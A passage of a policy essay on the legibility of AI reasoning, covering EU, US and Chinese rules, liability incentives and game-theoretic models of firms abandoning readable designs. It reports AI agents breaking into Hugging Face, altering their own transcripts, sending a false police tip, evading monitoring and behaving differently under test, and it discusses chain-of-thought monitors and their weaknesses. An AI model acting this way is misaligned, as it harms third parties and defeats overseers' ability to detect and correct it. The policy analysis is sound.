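Articles 53 and 55 cover general-purpose models, such as the language models behind chatbots. Article 53 requires developers to document a model's architecture, training and evaluation results for regulators, and to give companies that build on the model enough information to use it. A chapter of the European Commission's Code of Practice sets out what this documentation should contain. Article 55 adds duties for the most capable models, which the Act classes as posing "systemic risk". Their developers must reduce serious risks, report serious incidents, protect the models from theft, and test them by methods that include simulated attacks.

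Neither article requires readable internals. Both have applied since August 2, 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, another part of the Code, is a voluntary way to comply with Article 55. Developers who sign it must send a Model Report to the AI Office, the Commission's supervisor for these models, by the time they release a model. The report must describe the model's architecture at a high level and explain how it differs from the developer's other models. The developer must also keep a detailed description for at least ten years and hand it over on request.

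Measure 7.5, the clause on legibility, requires developers to report anything that helps the AI Office understand whether a model materially changes the risks. One example is a new architecture that makes models much more efficient or capable. Another is information about whether safeguards still work, such as when a model's chain of thought is "less legible by humans".

The Code does not set a scale for measuring legibility or forbid developers to reduce it. But a signatory may release a model only after finding its risks acceptable, and must justify that finding in its report. Suppose a developer's justification relies on a monitor that reads chains of thought and catches 80% of attempted sabotage. If the next model's chains of thought are so short that the monitor catches only 40%, three times as many attempts get through, and the developer has to add other safeguards or hold the model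 back. A developer that never relied on chains of thought would have much less to explain in its report when they became less legible.

TNW's article on the debate about OpenAI's Astra is mostly accurate about the Model Report. The report is due by the model's release, covers evaluations and safeguards, and includes at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. However, the article doesn't mention Measure 7.5, which is the closest match to what Korbak and colleagues had asked developers to disclose. It also omits an exception that lets the AI Office accept the full report up to 15 business days late from a developer acting in good faith. The developer must still immediately send an interim report with the Measure 7.5 information, so the exception doesn't let it delay disclosing a less legible chain of thought.

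TNW adds that only inputs and outputs remain once a model stops reasoning in text. But the Code says that evaluators should have access, where appropriate, to a model's internal numbers. It recommends at least 20 business days for most evaluations, which is long enough to run probes and many other interpretability tools. Evaluators can therefore try to read the internals, but the developer doesn't have to ensure that they succeed.

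### American and Chinese rules

Transformer's *What the EU code of practice actually requires* described a 2025 draft of California's SB 53 as an even lighter version of the EU code. The law took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework, publish a report with each new frontier model that summarises their assessments of catastrophic risk, and notify the state of critical safety incidents. These incidents include a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, if this materially increases the risk of a catastrophe. A developer that can't read its model's reasoning is less likely to discover such deception, so it may have fewer incidents to report.

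New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, requires large developers to publish safety plans and to report incidents within 72 hours. LaRoche (2026), in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws*, points out that state laws don't specify what investigation must follow a report or what evidence developers must keep. A company could report an incident on time and then delete the chain of thought that would have explained it.

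Three major AI proposals were before Congress in December 2026, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet*. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. The FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. The MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model's release. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models' unintended actions harm third parties. None of the main provisions depends on whether anyone can read a model's internals, though evaluators inside a company would be well placed to try to read them.

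China relies mainly on filings and tests. Under rules from 2023, providers of generative AI that could influence public opinion must carry out a security assessment and file details of their algorithms. They must also explain how the algorithms work if inspectors ask. That could in principle extend to a network's internals, but the rules don't specify how much anyone has to understand. A 2024 technical standard is much more precise about outputs. In a random sample of at least 1,000 test questions, 90% of the answers must be acceptable. China's data-protection law also lets people demand an explanation of automated decisions that greatly affect them.

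| Provision | Status in December 2026 | Main demand | Readable internals? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 11 | Applies to credit scoring from December 2027 | Documentation, including test results | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 13 | Applies to credit scoring from December 2027 | Outputs that users can interpret, and instructions | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Applies to credit scoring from December 2027 | Effective human oversight, including interpretation of outputs | No, though available tools count |
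| EU AI Act, Article 86 | Date open to argument | Explanation of a decision | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 53 | In force | Documentation, including test results | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | In force | Test results, risk reduction and incident reports | No |
| EU Code of Practice, safety chapter | Voluntary | Documentation and test results | No, but developers should report a less legible chain of thought |
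| California's SB 53 | In force | Published documentation and incident reports | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | Applies from January 2027 | Published documentation and incident reports | No |
| FRONTIER Act | Proposal | Test results | Not among its main provisions |
| MONITOR Act | Proposal | Test results, with approval before release | Not among its main provisions |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Test results, with evaluators inside companies | Not among its main provisions |
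| China's generative AI rules | In force | Filings and test results | No clear standard |

### The argument from accountability

*Suspicious Minds* (Cullen O'Keefe and Winter, 2026) argues that AI that people can't monitor undermines accountability, and that AI should not be made more capable in ways that make it harder to scrutinize. It opens with the incidents of 2026, described in the language of criminal law. For example, it says that OpenAI's agents carried out a "conspiracy" to break into Hugging Face's systems, and that agents from Anthropic sent a false tip to a real police department.

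Many laws depend on a person's state of mind. Someone who gives the police false information, for example, usually commits a crime only if they know it is false. An AI agent's logs would show the text of a false tip it sent to the police, but not whether the agent had treated the police department as part of a simulation, though its chain of thought might show that.

Prosecutors can prove a state of mind with direct or circumstantial evidence, as Just Security explains. Circumstantial evidence works fairly well for people, because jurors know from experience what someone who wipes a hard drive is probably thinking. They have no such experience with AI agents, and an agent may have arrived at the same action in an unfamiliar way. So when a model stops writing out its reasoning, investigators lose direct evidence where circumstantial evidence is weak.

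O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues argue in *Law-Following AI* (2025) that developers should design AI agents to obey human laws. Readable reasoning would also help regulators enforce this proposal. A regulator could check from behaviour alone whether an agent driving a car keeps to the speed limit. Checking whether an agent follows laws against fraud is harder, because a false statement may be a lie or a mistake.

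However, an AI agent's state of mind has little direct effect on criminal liability under current law. Tech Policy Press explains that a company can commit most crimes only through a person with a guilty mind, who would be an employee in the United States or a senior manager in England. An agent's chain of thought would mainly be evidence about those people, such as whether engineers saw the agent's plan to break into a server and let it continue.

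Prosecutors can also rely on wilful blindness, meaning that someone deliberately avoided learning the facts. Under a test the US Supreme Court set in 2011, the person must believe that a fact is highly probable and take deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. A developer that chose a less readable architecture to save money would rarely meet this test, but one that switched off a monitor because it kept detecting break-ins might.

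The investigation of the Hugging Face break-in supports the case for readable text more than for readable internals. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) describes how investigators from Redwood Research and METR, which evaluates AI models, spent six days at OpenAI, working mainly from about 1,300 transcripts of what the agents had written. METR could not run the main model involved, and its 91-page report never uses the word "interpretability".

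The transcripts were imperfect evidence, because the agents had looked for ways to edit them. METR found small alterations in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated and could not rule out better-hidden ones. Even so, OpenAI said that its current chain-of-thought monitor, which was not running at the time, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

### The case for judging behaviour alone

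One view is that the law should set standards for what AI systems do and let developers choose how to meet them. People can't inspect one another's brain cells, as Warwick Business School points out, and societies mostly manage without doing so. A driving examiner, for example, assesses candidates by watching them drive. Standards for behavior would also avoid tying the law to interpretability tools that may soon be out of date.

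Behaviour can be better evidence than a model's explanations. Arcuschin and colleagues found Claude Sonnet 4's religious bias by using paired loan applications, not by reading its explanations. A court that wanted to know whether a lender discriminates would learn more from 2,500 paired applications than from as many explanations.

Reading a model's internals also adds little when someone can check each output independently. *The Real Problem with AI Might Be a Legal One* (Charles, 2026) gives the example of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers that Levent Alpöge and Claude proved in 2026. Others could verify the proof without knowing how Claude had found it. And readable internals don't make a system safe if a company uses it for a task it hasn't been tested on, or if nobody is responsible for its mistakes.

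The comparison with people has limits. Courts do investigate what people were thinking, and can question witnesses and punish those who lie. People also resemble one another enough that a driving test on a few streets is good evidence of how someone will drive elsewhere, but a model can fail in ways no human driver would. If one input in a million triggers a hidden instruction, a test of 100,000 random inputs would miss it about 90% of the time.

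Models may also behave differently when they suspect they are being tested, as Claude Opus 4.6 often seemed to. Henry argues that this defeats testing but doesn't obviously defeat reading what the model computes.

Behavioural standards should therefore work best where tests resemble real use and the system can't distinguish the two. Credit models like nuFormer come close to this, because a record from last year gives the network much the same input in a test as in a real application. Language models that work as agents are further from it, so a legal requirement for readable internals would be easier to justify for them than for a bank's credit model, although the duty to explain decisions falls on banks.

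### Does the law reward readable systems?

Making a system readable does little to help it through the approval process. The EU's AI Act lets most suppliers of stand-alone high-risk systems assess their own compliance, so no official has to understand a credit model before a bank uses it. For language models, the law firm Paul, Weiss reports that the AI Office will treat developers who follow the Code as complying with the Act, and will work with signatories to bring models to market "without delay". A developer that files the right reports can get this benefit even if its model is unreadable.

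Some narrower rules favour legibility. US lenders must give refused applicants the main specific reasons for the refusal, and some medical software can avoid regulation as a device if clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations.

A readable model may also reduce the cost of complying with Articles 13, 14 and 86. A bank with a scorecard can print the points behind each refusal, while a bank with a large network has to build and check a separate method of explanation. In the earlier example, a bank that bore two-thirds of the losses made more money with the unreadable model, by an amount equal to 1% of its annual profit. The readable model would have to save the bank more than that in compliance costs to be the more profitable choice. A large bank is unlikely to save that much on one model.

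Liability could give companies a stronger incentive to make models readable, but it can also discourage them from doing so. Charles explains that someone suing for negligence generally has to link the injury to the defendant's carelessness, and that when several automated systems contribute to a decision, the evidence for this link may never have been recorded. A company that keeps readable records makes the case against it easier to prove. In *Behind the Curtain*, VandeHei and Allen (2026) expect countless court fights over AI in which lawyers can draw on a historic paper trail, and chains of thought would add to it.

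Suppose a readable driving system has a 1% chance each year of a fault that causes $10 million of harm, and an unreadable one has a 2% chance. If victims win 60% of cases against the maker of the readable system, its expected liability is

1% × 60% × $10 million = $60,000.

If they win only 20% of cases against the maker of the unreadable system, its expected liability is

2% × 20% × $10 million = $40,000.

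The unreadable system causes twice as much expected harm as the readable one, but its maker pays a third less. If victims won 60% of cases against either company, the maker of the unreadable system would pay $120,000.

The EU has moved toward requiring this. Its revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must adopt by December 9, 2026, covers software, including AI. Courts will be able to order companies to disclose evidence. They must also presume a defect or its link to the harm if the victim shows that it is likely and technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. The company can then try to prove otherwise, which should be easier if it can show how its system reached the decision. But the directive covers only injury, damaged property and lost data, so it wouldn't help someone wrongly refused a loan.

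Weil (2026), in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, argues that American liability law needs three changes before AI companies will be held accountable for what their systems do. The important change for legibility would be one that stopped companies from benefiting when victims can't prove what happened. Rules on keeping evidence would help too. The EU code requires developers to keep records of serious incidents for at least five years and to analyse their root causes, but lets them state that they don't yet have some of the information.

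### What a legibility rule would have to measure

A law that only required AI to be "legible" would not specify who must be able to read it. Brookings notes that developers, specialists, users and regulators need different things from an explanation. The law would therefore also have to name a reader, a question and a time limit. For example, it could require that a bank examiner with one week's access be able to identify the patterns that most affected a sample of refusals.

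The examiner's answers would also have to be true. Harding's use test offers a way to check them, since removing a pattern the examiner has identified should change the decisions it supposedly caused. Without such a check, the rule would reward companies for convincing explanations even if they were false.

The rule would also have to set a maximum rate of missed faults. A regulator could have a developer train copies of a model with known faults and ask examiners to find them. If the examiners find the fault in every copy, the number of copies n needed to show with 95% confidence that they catch at least a fraction r of such faults satisfies

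rⁿ ≤ 0.05.

It takes 14 copies to show a catch rate of at least 80%, and 59 to show at least 95%. Testing with that many copies would be practical for a small credit model but very expensive for a leading language model. AI auditors in the studies by Sheshadri and colleagues and by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues would have failed even the 80% test.

A rule that is easier to apply could limit a model's opaque serial depth, which developers can calculate from the design alone. A limit of 20,000 would allow every open model that reasons in text and would rule out most designs based on long chains of continuous thoughts. But it would not address improvements in reasoning without text that come from better pretraining.

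Fixed limits also become outdated. The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The experts who led the drafting of the European Commission's safety chapter assumed that its duties would apply to only 5 to 15 developers, but warned that hundreds of models could soon exceed the limit.

A regulator could also compare each model with its predecessor, as Measure 7.5 does with the words "less legible". This avoids the need to define an absolute standard, but small losses add up. If a regulator accepted a 5% fall in a monitorability score with every release, the score could fall by 40% over ten releases without breaking the rule. Delaney, Guest and Araujo, in *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability*, expect monitoring to become more important as companies and governments use AI where more is at stake, so a standard that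 is adequate today may be too low a few releases later. A regulator could prevent the gradual decline by comparing every model with one fixed baseline.

Developers would train models to score well on whichever measure a regulator chose. Examiners could keep secret some of the faults they plant as tests, but they can't plant concepts that humans don't understand, so a certificate could show at most that examiners can find the kinds of fault they already know about.

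## Why might firms provide less legibility than they would all prefer?

The law leaves AI developers mostly free to decide how readable their models are, and each developer weighs mainly its own gains and losses. Economists call a decision's effect on people who had no part in it an externality. A public good, such as the light from a lighthouse, is something many people can use at once and nobody can easily keep others from using. Firms tend to do too much of what harms others and supply too little of any public good, because most of the effect falls on someone else.

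*Astra is hard to monitor*, an essay from September 2026, calls readable chains of thought both a private and a public good, and concludes that AI companies will give up too much readability by default.

### What firms share

Published research methods are a public good. After Fraser-Taliente and colleagues described how to translate a network's vectors into text, any developer could train the same kind of system on its own models. A company that keeps its methods secret avoids helping its rivals, but several companies may then pay for the same research.

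AI companies only partly share the public's trust. Nick Reese, a former US Homeland Security official, said in ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) that people tolerate significant AI failures but not airline crashes. If they became less tolerant, one company's accident could bring stricter rules for the whole industry. But some customers would move to a rival, so an accident can also help other firms.

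Many of the benefits of avoiding accidents go to people outside the industry. Hugging Face had no say in how readable OpenAI's models were before those models attacked it. Even if all AI developers agreed on the level of legibility that suited them best, they could still choose too little for everyone else.

The last shared benefit is a norm against unreadable designs. As long as every developer follows it, none has to match a rival's opaque model. But one prominent exception can persuade the others to abandon it.

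### A game with four firms

Suppose four firms sell similar models. A firm that switches to an opaque design gains 3 (perhaps in hundreds of millions of dollars) because its models become cheaper or better. Each switch also costs every firm 1, including the one that switches, through accidents, lost trust and stricter rules. If k firms switch, each of them ends up with 3 − k, and each firm that stays legible ends up with −k.

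| Rivals that have switched | Firm stays legible | Firm switches | Firm switches and pays a penalty of 1 per legible rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 | −1 |
| 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| 2 | −2 | 0 | −1 |
| 3 | −3 | −1 | −1 |

Without the penalty, a firm gains 2 by switching, whatever its rivals do. All four therefore switch and end up with −1 each, although each would have had 0 if none had switched. Every manager may understand this and still switch, because a firm that stays legible alone ends up with −3.

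In general, if a switch gains a firm g and costs each of n firms c, the firms are in this trap when

c < g < nc.

With four firms and a cost of 1, a gain between 1 and 4 would lead each firm to switch to less readable models, even though all four would be better off if none did. If better tools for building readable models reduced the gain from 3 to 0.9, no firm would switch. If the gain were 5, all the firms would be better off switching, though outsiders might still be worse off.

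A larger private loss has the same effect as a smaller gain. If a firm that couldn't debug its opaque model lost 3.5 instead of 1, it would lose 0.5 by switching. If liability made a firm pay a fraction t of the 3 that its switch costs its rivals, its net gain would be

3 − 1 − 3t,

which becomes negative when t exceeds two-thirds. Opacity can keep t low, however, by making harm harder to prove.

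The last column of the table adds a penalty of 1 to a firm that switches for each rival that is still legible. Such a penalty could arise if, for instance, legible rivals advertised the difference or regulators singled out the firm that switched. A firm whose rivals are all legible now loses 1 by switching. If one rival has switched, the firm does equally well either way, and if two or three have, it does better by switching too. Economists call this an assurance game, because each firm will stay legible if it is confident that the others will.

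An assurance game can end with all the firms legible or all of them opaque, depending on what they believe about each other. If every firm wrongly believed that two of its rivals had switched to opaque systems, all four would switch and make the belief true. In the original game, the same false belief would make no difference, because each firm would have switched anyway.

### Racing to be first

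Firms are more tempted to cut corners if the first to build a very powerful AI gains a lasting advantage. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this situation as a race between teams. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of precautions s between 0 (none) and 1 (complete). The team with the highest capability minus precautions wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

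A team gets 1 if it wins and its AI succeeds, 0 after any disaster, and 1 − e if another team succeeds, where e is the level of enmity between teams. If e is 1, a rival's success is as bad for the team as a disaster. The model covers precautions in general, which would include a readable design if it slows a team down.

If no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included, the risk of disaster is

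1 − μ ÷ (e × n)

for n teams, or zero if μ is at least e × n. With μ at 2 and enmity at 1, two teams would run no risk and four would run a 50% risk. The risk is lower when capability matters more than cutting corners and when the teams mind less about losing.

The result changes when everyone can see everyone else's capability. Suppose enmity is 1 and the leading team is 0.3 ahead of the next. If the leader sets its precautions at 0.3, the second team can't do better than a tie even by abandoning all of its own. So the leader wins with precautions of only 0.3, and runs a 70% risk of disaster. The formulas in the paper give these average risks for four teams:

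| Importance of capability (μ) | Enmity (e) | Nobody's capability known | Each team knows only its own | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 0% | 20% | 39% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 60% | 61% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 50% | 68% | 61% |

Ignorance is always safest in this model, which surprised Armstrong and colleagues. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks when that capability is low, but a weak team wins only if all the others are weak too, which is uncommon when μ is high. Full information is more dangerous than private information in such cases because two strong teams can easily be close in capability. When μ and enmity are both low, as in the last row, full information is safer.

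Adding teams raises the risk if no team's capability is known or if every team's is. If each team knows only its own capability, adding teams can lower the risk when μ, the importance of capability relative to skimping on safety, is high, because the winner is then less likely to be a weak team. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that groups could reduce the danger by building trust, sharing technology or merging.

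Their result is about knowing how capable rivals are, so it doesn't support hiding how readable a model is, though the same disclosure might reveal both. *Could internal model transparency tame the AI race* argues for much more openness, with companies giving rivals access to their internal models. No company could then stay far ahead for long, and safety teams at Anthropic or Google DeepMind might have found problems in the internal OpenAI model that led the Hugging Face attack. In the race model, narrower gaps between teams would make the leader less careful, but each team would also lose less if a rival won. The model doesn't show which effect would be larger in practice.

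The model also assumes that each team knows exactly how much risk it adds by dropping a precaution. AI developers disagree about how large that risk is, and a team that underestimates it would take fewer precautions than the model predicts.

### Astra as a precedent

A norm against unreadable designs existed before OpenAI released Astra. In a January 2026 issue brief, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommended that developers prefer architectures that need written reasoning until interpretability tools provide similar insight. It also suggested that developers might turn down a change that made a model slightly more capable but its reasoning much harder to read.

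However, the Forum qualified its advice with "all else equal" and said that other considerations could override it. All else is not equal for a firm that gains 3 by switching, so the recommendation carries less weight as competition increases.

When The Information reported that Astra used recurrent depth, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that OpenAI seemed to be violating "one of the few redlines" in the industry, according to Kahn. Several other experts told Kahn that they feared the precedent more than Astra itself. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind took a similar view in a post quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*. Nanda wasn't very worried about a model with twice GPT-4's effective number of layers, but was worried about a gradual slide towards a large number of loops.

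Pachocki replied that he wanted to prevent "a race into unmonitorability kicked off by confused reporting". Micah Carroll, also of OpenAI, said it would be incredibly stupid if a false belief about OpenAI's models started such a race. These remarks make sense in an assurance game, where a rumour can change what firms do. But they are weak evidence that the companies are in one, because OpenAI also had an obvious interest in showing that it had not broken the norm.

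Whether Astra broke the norm depends on how the norm is defined. *Categorical taboos are much better than threshold taboos* compares two definitions. A categorical taboo prohibits a model from feeding its internal results back through the same layers without writing them down. A threshold taboo allows this for up to a certain number of steps before the model must write something readable. Astra would break the categorical taboo if it uses any recurrence, but we can't tell whether it would break the threshold taboo because nobody has agreed on the number of steps.

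Technical experts mostly prefer a threshold, since a 128-layer model looped eight times is not inherently harder to monitor than one with 1,024 layers. The essay argues for the categorical rule because it is easier to enforce. Its example is nuclear weapons, the smallest of which are less powerful than the largest conventional bombs. A ban based on explosive power would make more physical sense, but once countries allowed small nuclear weapons, they would have no natural place to stop.

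The categorical rule would forbid a looped model but allow an equally deep one without loops. A developer that gave up an efficient design to comply would therefore gain very little monitorability, and might soon stop following the rule.

### What rivals have done since

As of early December 2026, no leading rival appears to have announced that it was adopting looped designs or that it would never use them. Nanda's post was a personal view, not a promise by Google DeepMind.

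Outsiders can't easily check how legible a company's models are. Companies with closed models often keep basic facts about them secret. For example, *Mythos Begets Fable, Cursor's Composer 2.5, Agents Building Agents* lists the parameter count of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 as undisclosed. Redwood Research doesn't know the opaque serial depth of any closed model, but would be surprised if one had more than twice the depth of the deepest open model that reasons in text. The nearest public sign of a competitor moving toward less legibility is the open model Kimi-K3, which has somewhat concerning extra depth because it uses a different kind of recurrent layer.

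The silence could mean that rivals are holding back, that they tried looping and found little benefit, or that they are using it in secret. Rivals have to guess too, which makes restraint hard to sustain, because in an assurance game a firm holds back only if it expects the others to do the same.

### Making designs visible

Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) would replace the guessing with reports that outsiders verify. Companies would publish the rough range of opaque serial depth across all their general-purpose models at least as capable as the best public model from six months earlier. The range would cover internal prototypes too, because a design is easier to abandon early.

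The outside verifiers might not need to see the designs, because they could interview employees and give them a way to report false statements. A company could state its model's depth as a multiple of a known open model's, which would reveal less to competitors. It would also publish how it intends to trade performance against monitorability, and let outside experts test its models, perhaps every six months. In the hardest tests, the experts would train a model to do a forbidden task without revealing the task in its chain of thought.

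Publishing a number doesn't change the payoffs in a single round of the four-firm game. It matters more when firms meet repeatedly and can respond to one another. Suppose all four stay legible as long as nobody cheats, and all switch once they discover a cheat. A cheat gains 2 per release until the others find out, and everyone gets −1 per release after that. Suppose also that a firm values each release at 90% of the one before. If cheating stays hidden for three releases, it brings in

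2 + 1.8 + 1.62 = 5.42,

and the later losses come to 7.29, so it doesn't pay. If it stays hidden for four, the gains rise to 6.88 and the losses fall to 6.56, so it does. For a firm that releases a major model every two months, a reliable report every six months would be just fast enough.

This works only if the firms expect to keep competing. A company that expects the next model or two to decide the race would care much less about what its rivals do later.

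Depth reports would also miss some changes. Redwood Research notes that AI agents could exchange unreadable internal data with only a small increase in depth. It therefore suggests also reporting how well models perform without written reasoning, compared with their overall performance. This would help reveal improvements from better pretraining.

### Joint promises and antitrust law

In Astra's system card, OpenAI has already promised not to accept further losses of monitoring "beyond a limit" without new ways to show that its models are aligned. The card does not give the limit, so rivals can't tell whether OpenAI has kept the promise.

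Several researchers want an industry-wide promise. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts the effects of AI, urged Pachocki to help create a common standard with precise technical terms. Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, then at OpenAI, called for a commitment by several labs.

Others at OpenAI doubted that a promise about chains of thought was worth making. Joshua Achiam argued that the technique was too brittle for everyone to coordinate around. Yo Shavit of the OpenAI Foundation replied that a method's eventual failure was no reason to break it early, while it was still useful and had no replacement. A standard could partly address Achiam's objection by setting a minimum rate at which monitors must catch misbehaviour and letting developers choose the method, but that rate would be much harder to measure than depth.

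The industry came closest to a joint position on the pace of development. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei and Pachocki, signed the statement "Pacing the Frontier". Fortune (2026) reports that it asked the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that became necessary. On September 12, Amodei published an essay calling for a slower pace. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Elon Musk, Altman and Demis Hassabis publicly agreed with the essay's general direction within nine hours.

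A slower pace would give interpretability tools time to catch up, but none of the four promised to keep models readable. The most relevant proposal was to give outside evaluators offices, badges, company laptops and lasting access like an employee's. ABC News reports that Amodei committed Anthropic to this without waiting for anyone else, and that Altman said OpenAI would follow. Such evaluators would be well placed to verify the kind of report that Redwood Research proposes.

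The venture capitalist David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, challenged Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down voluntarily without waiting for the government. Anthropic's answer, quoted in Dawn, was that a pause by one lab "would change who the front-runner is" but accomplish much less than a wider one. In the four-firm game, a firm that stays legible alone gets the worst result in the table, which supports Anthropic's argument.

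Acting together creates a legal risk for firms. On September 18, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that statements by the companies' leaders amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors to slow down (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, though Altman had said safety work didn't need to wait for one. In the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the antitrust experts who responded opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

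American antitrust law mainly targets agreements between competitors and leaves firms free to make similar decisions independently. A pact against looped designs could be harder to defend than a general call for caution, because looping makes models cheaper to run and customers could argue that the pact raised their prices. *Astra is hard to monitor* suggests that companies could make separate commitments that are not technically an agreement. Separate public promises might be enough in an assurance game if outsiders verified them. They would not be enough in the original game, because each firm would still gain by breaking its promise.

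### Public money and mandates

Governments could pay for research that no single firm finds worthwhile. Suppose a new tool for reading models would cost 2 to develop and save each of the four firms 1. No firm would pay 2 to save 1, although the four together would save 4. A public grant would solve this without any firm having to trust the others, provided the researchers published the tool.

Grants have a less certain effect on which designs firms choose. If a grant funded a tool that made readable models cheaper, firms would gain less by switching to opaque ones. But a tool that helped engineers debug opaque models would reduce what a firm itself loses by switching, and so could encourage it to switch. The switch might not matter if the tool also reduced the risk of accidents. If the tool found only the faults that the firm itself would pay for, outsiders could end up worse off.

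A mandate changes the payoffs directly. In the original game, an expected penalty above 2 would keep every firm legible. A fine of 10 with a 25% chance of detection would be enough, since it gives an expected penalty of 2.5. Pachocki wants binding safety standards that auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce. The policy writer Dean Ball compares such audits to financial audits of public companies. He complains that people were instead arguing about Astra on social media with almost no reliable information.

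The hardest problem for a mandate is a competitor it doesn't cover. If a rule binds three of the four firms, the fourth switches and gets 2, while the three legible firms get −1 each, the same as if everyone switched. If the rule binds only two, those two get −2 each and would do better without it. Real firms differ in size, but the calculation shows why a rule needs to cover most of an industry before the firms it binds will support it.

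Amodei accepts a similar limit on slowing down. Berkowitz quotes him as writing that democracies can slow down only by as much as their companies' lead over China's, or Chinese projects will pull ahead. He hopes governments can eventually negotiate limits on AI, and considers a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses the easiest to achieve. A rule about readable designs would probably be harder to achieve, because an inspector would have to verify something inside a rival country's models.

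### Do firms gain enough to invest anyway?

Developers may receive enough of the benefit of legibility to provide it without a norm or a mandate. OpenAI relied on chains of thought to investigate the Hugging Face attack, and considered buying Goodfire for billions of dollars. Carroll expects monitorability to become a major bottleneck for responsible developers soon. *Astra is hard to monitor* extends this to irresponsible developers, because few customers would use a powerful system that had become unreliable and that nobody could monitor. In the four-firm game, a private loss above 3 would keep every firm legible.

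This is a good reason to expect developers to buy some legibility, but they may still buy too little. Suppose spending an extra $10 million on monitoring would save a developer $8 million, its three rivals $1 million each, and the public $5 million. The total benefit would be $16 million, but the developer would lose $2 million. It would still pay for any monitoring that saved it more money than the monitoring cost, so its monitoring budget could be large and growing and still leave worthwhile work undone.

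OpenAI's behaviour fits this account. Korbak described chain-of-thought monitoring as a core part of the company's safety strategy with no good substitute, yet OpenAI released Astra after measuring a substantial decline in monitorability. The release doesn't prove that OpenAI ignored the effects on others, because it also judged Astra to be better aligned than its predecessor. Private incentives could still become strong enough to keep models monitorable if unmonitored models caused their developers serious losses. *Astra is hard to monitor* warns that this might not happen quickly enough to prevent a disaster, and by then a developer might have built its products around a design that is expensive to change.
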